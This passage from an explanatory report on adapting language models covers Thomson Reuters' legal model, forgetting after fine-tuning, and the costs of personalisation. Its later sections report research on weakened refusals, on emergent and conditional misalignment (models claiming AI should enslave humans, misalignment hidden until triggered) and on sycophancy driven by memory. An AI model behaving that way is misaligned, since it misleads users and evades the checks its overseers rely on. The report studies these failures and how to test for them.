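θ₀ is the model before continued pre-training, θ₁ is the model after it, and α is the share of the change to keep. They tried training runs of 20 to 200 billion tokens with several learning rates and values of α. Intensive training followed by a merge that kept only a modest share of the change gave the best results for both law and general abilities.

For the third step, Chen and colleagues used two stages of DPO instead of the usual fine-tuning on model answers, which they had found quickly eroded other skills. Where exact facts or formats mattered, they added a term that rewarded the model for imitating the better answer. They created many of the questions from the company's documents. One model wrote a question that a document could answer, several models answered it without seeing the document, and a judge that could see the document picked the better answer.

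Documents leave out much of what an experienced lawyer knows. Kardos-Nyheim (2026), in *How we built Thomson*, gives the example of an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses, which deserves close attention in most commercial contracts but rarely in a confidentiality agreement. The company employed lawyers who had recently been in practice to supply such judgements. Experts also disagree. On an outside benchmark that he cites, three legal experts scored the same answers on a ten-point scale, and their scores deviated by nearly two points. Training on uncorrected scores would teach a model a vague average of incompatible standards, so the company put much of its effort into making its experts' marking consistent.

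Reinforcement learning started with short tasks and moved on to whole research projects. The model planned a search, queried the company's legal databases, read what it found and wrote a report with citations. Other models checked the report against a list of required points and compared its claims with the sources it cited. In a smaller version of Thomson, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from about 47% to 65% during the first stage, and the share without a citation fell from 13% to 1%.

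The running times in the technical report give the following totals for the large model, on Nvidia's B200 processors.

| Stage | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Changing the model's values | 210 |
| Continued pre-training | 36,300 |
| DPO | 1,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, including the models that scored it | 50,500 |

The last three stages make up the final training run, which lasted three weeks and cost less than $450,000, about 1% of the roughly $40 million spent on the whole programme over two years. The rest paid for staff, legal experts, outside partners and earlier experiments. Some of that work is reusable, so the next version should cost much less, but a company starting from scratch should expect costs beyond the final training run. Thomson Reuters also had advantages that are hard to buy. According to Lorica, the company has more than 3,000 legal and tax experts and several trillion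 tokens of content, and has so far used less than 10% of that content for continued pre-training.

### What the model gained and lost

Chen and colleagues tested Qwen, Snowdon and Thomson under the same conditions. The average covers 24 tests, and higher scores are better.

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 73.0 | 73.6 | 78.5 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
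| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Legal agent tasks | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |
| Legal research reports | 87.3 | 78.4 | 88.9 |
| Instruction following | 85.6 | 87.3 | 91.4 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 95.5 | 94.0 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |

Thomson's average came within a point of the 79.5 scored by Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the comparison. But political neutrality, long documents and legal agent tasks accounted for nearly two thirds of the gain over Qwen, and the average gain on the other 21 tests was 2.3 points. The gain on long documents is also suspicious, because the large Qwen model's score of 53.0 may reflect a problem with how it handled the tests. A much smaller Qwen model scored 73.8 on them, and most of the gain appeared in Snowdon, after a light edit that is very unlikely to have taught the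 model to read better.

Chen and colleagues state that their method achieved these gains while "almost completely eliminating the forgetting problem", with mild forgetting only in coding. But their table also shows falls in factuality, robustness and mathematics. Robustness fell by 6.4 points, more than coding did. This matters for legal work because one of the two robustness tests measures whether a model recognises that a question leaves out necessary information.

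The falls in coding and factuality may be smaller than they look. Most of the coding loss came from a test of 89 command-line tasks, where the score dropped from 54.0 to 48.3, or by about five tasks. On a test of 731 programming problems, the score barely changed, from 33.8 to 33.2. For factuality, the results of a separate experiment in the same report imply that the unmodified Qwen model scored 71.6, below Thomson's score.

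Thomson improved on 20 of the 24 tests, so forgetting was limited, and probably much milder than after the company's early attempts with LoRA. But the method did not eliminate forgetting, and Kardos-Nyheim himself writes that no known remedy fully solves the problem.

The losses in coding, factuality and robustness all appeared in Snowdon, before the model had seen any of the legal training text. Chen and colleagues had found that changing Qwen's values left its general abilities within a point of where they started, but they used 18 short benchmarks with the model's step-by-step reasoning turned off. In the fuller tests, scores fell by 9 points for legal research reports and 14 for legal agent tasks. Later training more than made up for both losses but only partly repaired factuality and robustness. A company that checks for damage with a narrow set of tests could easily miss losses like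 these.

Kardos-Nyheim emphasises a different measure, whether the citations in a legal research report support its claims. Thomson scored 0.83 with the company's databases, while two leading general models scored 0.65 and 0.68 with the open web. This gap reflects the databases more than the training, since the unmodified Qwen model scored 0.85 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.86 with the same tools as Thomson. Training did make Thomson's legal reports more complete, raising their completeness score from 0.82 to 0.87.

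Using more computing power on each answer can replace some of the training. Chen and colleagues had models write three answers and then combine them into one. On four groups of tests, this raised Qwen's average from 65.1 to 71.2, just short of the 71.9 that Thomson reached with a single answer. Each combined answer takes about four times as much computing power, so the method suits difficult questions better than reviewing thousands of contracts.

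### What legal experts preferred

The company also ran a blind test with 35 attorney-editors, legal specialists who write and edit reference material. They asked 3,035 questions of the kind they would ask an assistant at work, about two thirds of them legal. For each question, they saw one answer from Thomson and one from a competitor, in random order, and said which they preferred. Thomson could search the company's legal databases and Reuters news, while the other models could search the web. Thomson's comparison with each competitor included some ties.

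| Competitor | Legal: Thomson preferred | Legal: competitor preferred | General: Thomson preferred | General: competitor preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 29% | 59% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 64% | 28% | 43% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 33% | 47% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 26% | 46% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 30% | 50% | 31% |

On a 100-point scale, the experts rated Thomson's legal answers 5 to 10 points higher for completeness and 6 to 9 points higher for usefulness. Ratings for legal soundness were nearly equal, with GPT-5.6 Sol slightly ahead.

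It is unclear how much of this preference comes from training and how much from access to better legal sources. When Thomson could search only the news, experts preferred the full system on 57% of legal questions and the restricted one on 24%, which suggests that the sources matter. But with no tools at all, Thomson did about as well on legal questions as the full system, which won 41% of comparisons and lost 40%. Perhaps searching only the news made legal answers worse than not searching at all. Chen and colleagues did not test the unmodified Qwen model with the same databases, which would have isolated the effect of training.

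The evaluators also had a lot in common with the people who shaped the model. Thomson Reuters employs around 1,500 attorney-editors, and experts like them wrote the model's training questions and chose between its answers. Lawyers at other firms might prefer different answers.

Hron told Lorica that Thomson handles only 5 to 10% of the inference (the computing that produces answers) in CoCounsel, the company's own legal assistant. Thomson mainly reviews large sets of documents, such as the contracts of a company that a client wants to buy. CoCounsel still uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for other work. Thomson is the default for document review, but a customer's administrators can switch to another model, according to LawNext. Hron expects Thomson's share to grow.

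### How other companies vary the recipe

Cursor used the recipe to fit a model to its product rather than to a body of knowledge. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model made from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with just over a trillion weights. Cursor continued pre-training it on mostly code, fine-tuned it briefly, and then ran reinforcement learning with the same tools the finished model uses in the product.

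Besides rewarding working code, the training penalised the model for starting a to-do list and leaving items unfinished, and for spending too long on a task. The penalty for length rose steeply at first and then levelled off, so ten wasted steps added more to the penalty on an easy request than near the end of a long one. The model therefore learned to answer simple requests quickly while still working through hard ones.

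Cursor also tested whether continued pre-training improves the results of reinforcement learning. It trained three versions of a smaller Qwen model with different amounts of continued pre-training, followed by the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards during it. This is useful evidence for continued pre-training, though it comes from a single model and only from coding.

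Cursor tested the finished model on tasks from its own engineers' sessions. The median request was 390 characters long, but the solution changed 181 lines of code. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on these tasks, a large improvement on earlier versions. However, Cursor's customers write different code, and the training did not adapt the model to any one of them. Cursor has since moved closer to building models from scratch. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reports that SpaceX's AI unit released Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with Cursor, in July 2026. The coding tool is now called Grok Build, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

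Reddit left most of the engineering to Amazon, whose Nova Forge service gives customers checkpoints of its Nova models (copies saved during training) and the infrastructure to train them further. CNBC put the price at $100,000 a year when the service launched in December 2025. Reddit used Nova Forge to train a model that helps moderate its communities, and reports that the model misses fewer threats and does work that used to require several models. This approach needs far fewer specialists than Thomson Reuters employed, but Nova is not an open-weight model, so Reddit depends on Amazon to keep running its version.

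### When the provider withdraws

OpenAI's customers have already run into that kind of dependence. OpenAI gives the following timetable for ending self-serve fine-tuning.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train one |
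| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer start new training jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with their fine-tuned versions |

A fine-tuned model keeps working only as long as its base model does. Suppose the developer's company fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer customers in its own style. It could train an improved version on the last permitted day and lose it eight days later. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but by then the company will have no self-serve way to fine-tune it, so it will have to describe the style in an instruction or include examples in the context. A newer model may follow such instructions well enough to replace the fine-tuned one, but the company has to test this and has little time. OpenAI announced the shutdown of these four models on 14 October 2026, giving three months' notice, although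 its stated minimum for generally available models is six. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated access after the shutdown date.

The company would lose the trained weights, because it never had a copy of them, but it would keep its training examples and tests, which it can use with any model. Organisations that fine-tune through a provider therefore have good reason to store their examples in a form that other services can read, and to keep checking how well an unmodified model does on the same tests.

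With an open-weight model, a company holds the weights itself and decides when to retire them. Even so, Thomson Reuters has changed its base model about half a dozen times, and C3 AI has repeated its training across five generations of models, because better ones kept appearing. Each change means training again, but both companies chose when to do this and built a repeatable process. They still depend on other companies to publish good models, and have no control over the data those companies used to train them.

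Fine-tuning remains available in other forms. Besides Amazon's service, Google's cloud platform offered fine-tuning of its Gemini 2.5 models in 2025. The same year, Thinking Machines, an American AI company, launched a service that trains LoRA adapters for open-weight models and lets customers download the adapters. Customers can keep using a downloaded adapter if the service closes, as long as they have the base model and somewhere to run it.

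Thomson Reuters may become a provider too. Hron told LawNext that some large law firms want to fine-tune its Thomson model on their own documents, and that the company is open to licensing it. The contract would need to specify what happens to a firm's version when Thomson Reuters changes the base model.

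## What a model loses when its weights are changed

Thomson lost some accuracy in coding, factuality and robustness, even though a large team had designed its training to prevent this. Researchers call such losses forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when they are severe. Further training can weaken the effects of a model's safety training as well as its knowledge and skills, even when the new training examples are good.

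### Why narrow training damages other abilities

A language model's skills share weights, so a matrix that helps it write Go may also help it translate French. When the developer's company fine-tunes a model on its code, training adjusts these shared weights only to reduce the model's error on that code. That error doesn't measure how well the model translates French, so training can make a change that improves its code slightly and damages its French badly.

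Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, approximate the damage as

increase in old error ≈ ½ · ΔθᵀHΔθ

Here Δθ is the change in the weights, and H measures how steeply the error on the original training text rises in each direction. A small change in a steep direction can do much more harm than a large change in a flat one. LoRA limits how many directions an update can use, but training still fits those directions to the new task.

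*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to show that fitting a particular style can disturb what a model has already learned, even if every training example is correct. This matters for private adapters because they are often meant to learn a style.

### How much models forget

An average score can hide forgetting, because a model that forgets ten answers and learns ten others scores the same as before, even if a user needed one of the forgotten answers. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore counted the questions that a model answered correctly before further training and wrongly afterwards, and corrected for lucky guesses. They used 12 benchmarks to compare almost 30 published models with the versions they were trained from.

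Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and larger models tended to forget less. Knowledge of culture often suffered most. Models trained on a narrow set of coding problems forgot a lot, while most of those trained on a broader mixture forgot less. Some of the loss was a failure to follow instructions. For example, coding models wrote their answers inside Python code or gave a number instead of the requested letter. The knowledge may still be in the weights in such cases, but the answer is no more useful to the user than if the knowledge were gone.

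Controlled experiments on single tasks have found much larger losses. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on one task and tested them on several others, including mathematics and safety. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate correct answers from a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own answers, and training made the correct ones more probable. The table shows changes in percentage points, and a negative loss means the score improved slightly.

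| Model and training task | Fine-tuning: gain on the task | Fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain on the task | Reinforcement learning: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
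| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning mainly because the model trains on text it wrote itself. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but Chen and colleagues got similar results without it in most settings. Supervised fine-tuning also caused little forgetting when the model wrote a fresh set of answers before each round of training, but using only answers from the original model was not enough.

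Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) explain the difference with a toy problem in *RL's Razor*. A small network must classify a handwritten digit as even or odd by naming a digit. Any even digit counts as a correct answer for an even one, so many different sets of answers are perfect. Reinforcement learning tends to settle on a set close to what the network already does, while supervised labels can move it to a distant one for no benefit.

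Shenfeld and colleagues measured the distance between the old and new models by the KL divergence between their outputs on the new task. This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy problem and 71% in language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58% in the toy problem. When the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the network's existing behaviour, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

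The rule has exceptions. Chen and colleagues found that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting from both kinds of training in published models, though those models differed in many other ways. Reinforcement learning can also learn the new task more slowly, as *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found with scientific questions.

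A company can often use reinforcement learning for code, because tests can score the result, but there is no such test for the developer's emails. An adapter that learns to imitate the emails is trained on text the base model would not have written, and this kind of training causes more forgetting. The small amount of data may limit the harm. Harmon and colleagues found little forgetting after brief training on small datasets, but they did not test private adapters.

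### Whether LoRA protects the base model

LoRA's reputation for forgetting less than full fine-tuning comes largely from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). After fine-tuning on code, models scored 0.509 on tests of their earlier abilities with LoRA and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.567 and 0.559.

LoRA causes less forgetting than full training partly because the model learns less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on one task after another. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full training and 0.6% with LoRA, but the fully trained model still ended with higher average accuracy across the tasks, 64.5% against 59.5%.

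The comparison depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Liu and colleagues tried a range of rates and saved copies of the models during training. For every LoRA copy of GPT-2, there was a fully fine-tuned copy that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. They found the same pattern when they trained Llama 2 7B on mathematics. When they considered only the rate that was best for learning, LoRA forgot less, as in the 2024 results. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), however, found that LoRA forgot less even when both methods had learned the new task equally well, though it adds that this is not guaranteed.

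Much of the research on adapters is too loosely controlled to show which method best limits forgetting. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, reviewed 64 papers that introduced adapter methods. Only nine clearly trained both the new method and its main rival more than once and reported how much the results varied, and only seven clearly tuned the learning rate separately for each. When Li, Lu and Liu tested six methods and tuned each separately, plain LoRA limited forgetting most consistently. It is a sensible default among adapters, but a high learning rate or too many passes over the training data can still damage the model. PLUM's model, for example, became incoherent after twenty passes.

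### Teaching a model new facts

Fine-tuning is better at changing how a model answers than at adding new facts to it. A 2024 paper, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that training a model on facts it could not already state made it give more wrong answers to questions it had previously answered correctly.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and looked for the cause. They trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not, then tested it on other facts it had known before training. In the first one or two passes through the training data, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93%. It learned the new facts more slowly, and as it did, its accuracy on the test facts fell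 by about 15 points. There was no such fall in a model trained only on facts it already knew.

When Kaplan and colleagues taught a model that an invented city called "Bergadena" was in Greece, it started making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When they used random codes instead of names, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. The damage came from overlap between new facts and similar ones the model had already learned, not from a lack of capacity. A company's own facts probably overlap a great deal with those already in the weights. The developer's employer, for example, gives "settlement" its own meaning, and many of its functions have names like those in public code.

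A model may also fail to use what it has learned. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which facts added by fine-tuning were only weakly linked to the model's other knowledge, which made it harder for the model to reason with them. Facts can also be tied to the wording of the training examples. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues showed that models fine-tuned on statements of the form "A is B" usually could not answer when asked who or what B was. A model trained on "`chargeAgain` repeats a declined charge" might therefore explain the function when asked about it by name, but fail to suggest it to someone who wants to repeat a declined charge.

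*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes findings that show the opposite problem, in which newly learned answers also become more probable in unrelated contexts. A model with this problem could recommend `chargeAgain` for a failed login. Retrieval avoids these problems by keeping the facts outside the weights, where the company can also correct them.

### Weaker refusals after harmless training

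Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. These refusals depend on the same weights as the model's other behaviour, and fine-tuning can weaken the refusals even if the new data has nothing to do with safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school mathematics problems substantially reduced the safety of a Gemma model and a Llama model, though less than training on harmful material did.

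How much fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals varies widely with the training data. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), training on selected harmless recordings raised the share of harmful requests that models complied with from single figures to as much as 87%. That figure is the worst case from deliberately selected data, so it is a poor guide to the average. The models could still recognise harmful requests but no longer reliably refused them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) likewise argues that harmless training disrupts the mechanism that turns a harmful request into a refusal. If so, refusals may be relatively easy to restore.

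Counting refusals can exaggerate how dangerous a fine-tuned model is, because a model may comply with a risky request and still give a harmless answer. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that fine-tuned models complied more often than they gave harmful answers. The two measures also agreed less in smaller models, perhaps because their answers were less coherent. A company that checks only one measure could misjudge its model's safety.

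### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, researchers reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws without warning the user. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users intend.

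In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and apparently neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues infer that both the content of the training examples and the intent they imply affect the model's behaviour.

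Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and several other kinds of data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. One proposed explanation, summarised in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), is that training makes a model generally bad more easily than it makes it bad in only one area. Different narrow datasets also seem to push models in nearly the same internal direction.

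The size of the effect is uncertain, because small details of the data and the test can change it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found at first that a few good examples could undo the misalignment almost at once, but most of this apparent recovery depended on the length of the answers. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a more careful test called EMERGE, which measures eight kinds of bad behaviour and excludes questions close to the training topic. They applied it to eight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in quite different ways. A single score is therefore not enough to describe a model's misalignment.

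In Domingues and colleagues' study, comparison models trained on the same questions with good answers showed almost no emergent misalignment, which is the most reassuring result for ordinary personalisation. Training on the developer's commit messages is therefore unlikely to make a model malicious, although it might still weaken the model's refusals. The effect of training on a company's codebase is less certain, since the code probably contains some security flaws. Most of the experiments used at least partly artificial data with a fault in every example, and it is unclear how far their results apply to real code with occasional mistakes.

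### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to mix general data into the training set, so that the formula again includes a term for the old abilities. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model customised this way from Nemotron 3 Super. The general data combined some of Nemotron's original fine-tuning data, which is public, with the unmodified model's answers to ordinary requests. Most companies don't have a model's original data, but they can generate answers with any model they can run.

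Training on general data can also hide misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations. The model gave misaligned answers in under 0.4% of cases on the standard test, but in 22.3% when instructed to format its answers as code. Even after further training on as many as 10,000 good conversations, some misalignment remained, though it appeared only when prompts resembled the original data. The same weakness affected an earlier comparison. GPT-4.1, trained on insecure code that users had asked for, became misaligned when the questions resembled its training prompts.

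A second remedy adds a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model:

L = L(new task) + λ · KL(earlier model's outputs ‖ new model's outputs)

A larger λ keeps the new model's outputs closer to the old ones. For the earlier model, Kaplan and colleagues used a copy that had learned the question format but none of the new facts. The loss of old facts fell from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the penalty. Penalising changes to the weights reduced forgetting much less, and so did using LoRA. This fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that changes in output predict forgetting better than changes in weights. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined a KL penalty with general data and found that this greatly reduced forgetting, including with LoRA, without impeding learning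 of the new task.

If the model doesn't need new facts, developers can freeze the parts that store facts. Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, which control how the model draws on earlier tokens. The model learned the question format and only 1% of the new facts, and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones. This method could suit an adapter for writing style, though they tested it on question answering and general instructions.

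Small adapters protect safety training less than their size suggests. LoRA weakened refusals in *RefusalGuard*, and Domingues and colleagues cite work in which a single adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, caused emergent misalignment. Changing the learning schedule may not help either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested different schedules and found none that clearly improved broad behaviour while the model learned the narrow task equally well.

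Averaging the new weights with the old ones worked for Thomson but is unreliable elsewhere. When Harmon and colleagues averaged three fine-tuned models with their base models, even a small share of the base weights made two of them worse, one severely. The third improved slightly overall. Thomson's careful tuning and later training may explain its better result.

With any of these methods, the finished model should still be tested on general knowledge, instruction following and safety, as well as on the new task. Some tests should resemble the training data, because standard questions can miss conditional misalignment.

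### A million models to test

Such testing is practical for a company with one customised model, but a provider with a private adapter for each user would have to repeat it for every adapter. EMERGE alone has 3,202 test items and requires ten answers to each open-ended one, so testing one adapter may involve generating up to 32,000 answers. If an answer averages 200 tokens and one GPU produces 5,000 tokens a second, this would take about 21 minutes, not counting the time the two models need to judge the answers. Tan and colleagues needed only 7 seconds to 7 minutes to train an adapter. Testing a million adapters would take about 356,000 GPU-hours, and the provider would have to repeat the tests whenever it retrained the adapters.

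The provider could test a sample instead. If one adapter in 1,000 had lost its refusals, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Finding one would reveal a fault in the training method, but the provider still wouldn't know which of the other 997,000 adapters were affected, and about 1,000 users would have a faulty one.

A provider could narrow the search with an inexpensive check on every adapter. The KL divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues used needs only the new task's data, so the provider could calculate it during training and examine the adapters that had moved furthest from the base model. This measure is an imperfect guide to lost abilities, and their tests did not measure refusals. A separate filter that checks the answers given to all users for dangerous content would also help, because the provider would have to evaluate only one filter,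 but it could miss subtler damage, such as a wrong fact.

Conditional misalignment is especially hard to find in private adapters because the prompts that trigger it resemble the training data, which differs for each user. To check for it properly, the provider would need to write a separate test for each user, based on messages and documents it may have promised not to read.

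## What goes wrong when a model knows its user

Giving a model information about its user can make its answers worse, even if its weights don't change. For example, the model may agree with the user too readily, or leave out a warning because she likes short answers. Most tests supply this information as text in the context, as current assistants do, but an adapter trained on the same information could cause similar failures.

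### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them rather than answer accurately. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students in the United States use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual assistant, and each sent 90 messages on average. Five models then answered ten requests for advice, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by the forum's readers. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

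The models answered with no context, with a student's conversations, and with a memory profile a model wrote from those conversations. The last two columns show the change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | With conversations | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
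| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |

For three of the models, a profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The prompt that supplied the profile also told the model to personalise its answer, and this instruction may matter more than the facts in the profile. Two other results support that explanation. Unrelated conversations with nothing about the student in them raised the rate by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama, and how well a model had understood the student's personality made no significant difference.

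Understanding the user did matter when the topic was politics. Two of the models explained ten areas of policy, and the students rated on a four-point scale how close each explanation came to their own views. Giving the models a student's conversations made no significant difference on average. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, the student rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to her views than when it could infer nothing.

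Memory can also preserve a user's mistake after the assistant has corrected it. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, and passed them to three commercial memory services, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. A model then answered a related multiple-choice question with the resulting notes in its context. The researchers counted how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any context.

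On science and medicine, GPT-5.2 switched in 1.1% of cases when it had the full conversation and in 2.6% to 3.7% when it had notes. On moral questions, its rate rose from 5.7% with the full conversation to between 18.1% and 41.2% with notes, depending on the service. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate on moral questions rose from 1.6% to 40.2% with Mem0. The effect was therefore small on science and medicine. Deferring to a user's moral view is easier to defend than repeating a medical error, even though the moral questions came from stories on which most people agree.

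The notes caused much of the trouble because they kept the user's claim and dropped the correction. With Mem0, the rate for moral questions was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the user's mistake, 42.1% when the assistant had criticised it, and 6.9% when the user had admitted it. The last rate was lower because the admission was in the user's own words. Bensal and colleagues tried three remedies with Mem0 and also measured how well the model recalled ordinary facts from long conversations.

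| Method | Switched to the user's answer (moral questions) | Correct recall |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0's usual notes | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| A warning that notes may contain opinions or mistakes | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Notes that also draw on the assistant's messages | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| A prose summary of both sides | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The summaries were about as short as the notes, so their advantage came from what they kept. However, the method could not revise older summaries and would probably get worse as a history grew. Notes that drew on the assistant's messages often recorded the user's mistake and the assistant's correction together as one contradictory opinion held by the user. A safer note would state who believed what, such as "the user thinks retries are always harmless; the assistant disagreed".

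*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates. It gave 18 models notes about a user's beliefs and then asked questions that called for an objective answer. The median model failed 97.8% of the tests by slanting its answers towards those beliefs. The tests were deliberately hard. A search program revised the notes and questions until they made models fail, and one bad answer out of three counted as a failure. The result shows that nearly every model has this weakness, but not how often it affects ordinary conversations.

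### Personal facts where they don't belong

How much a stored preference should influence an answer can depend on the request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives models three options: ignore the preference, let it support the answer, or let it dominate. Assistants often give the preference too much weight. In examples from *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), an assistant recommending a hotel brings up the user's past interest in cosmetic surgery, and another, asked about buying a car, tells the user to concentrate on an upcoming presentation.

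PersistBench tests this too, with 4 to 16 notes per user, including tempting ones that are irrelevant to the question. The median failure rate was 53%, but models ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. When Pulipaka and colleagues replaced the notes with ones from other tests, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12, so the models were reacting to particular notes that resembled the question in some way. The most common failure was letting notes about education influence answers to questions about health.

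A model can avoid this failure by ignoring its notes altogether, so Pulipaka and colleagues also asked questions that needed them. GPT-5.2 failed to make full use of the relevant notes in 23% of these questions, which suggests that it avoided the failure partly by ignoring its notes. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in only 2% and still kept irrelevant notes out of its answers in 82% of the other tests.

Filtering the notes before the model receives them involves the same trade-off. Admitting only notes that closely resembled the question reduced leakage from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failures on questions that needed the notes rose from 20% to 97%. When another model selected the notes, leakage fell to 31% and failures to use relevant notes rose only from 19% to 27%, but sycophancy hardly changed. The best balance came from an automatically optimised instruction for the model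 to sort notes by relevance and never treat the user's beliefs as established facts.

More elaborate memory systems seem to make the problem worse. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) asked models questions unrelated to the user's history and scored how well the answers avoided personal references. GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory, because it had nothing personal to mention. It scored 77.6 with simple retrieval and between 38.0 and 48.2 with three dedicated memory systems. These systems returned notes even when none was relevant, and the models examined gave each token of the notes more than twice as much attention as each token of the question. Five remedies applied to the notes after retrieval only partly fixed the problem, and the more effective ones often reduced recall.

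Personalised answers can be too narrow even when everything in them is relevant. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* combined 50 user profiles with 100 open requests for advice. The researchers pooled the models' suggestions for each request, about 20 options, marked the ones that would be useful to each user, and checked how many of those a personalised answer included. Across 13 models, personal context worsened the results by 41.7% on average. If the developer asks how to learn Go, an assistant that has noted her knowledge of Python might suggest only guides for Python programmers and omit the course her new employer runs.

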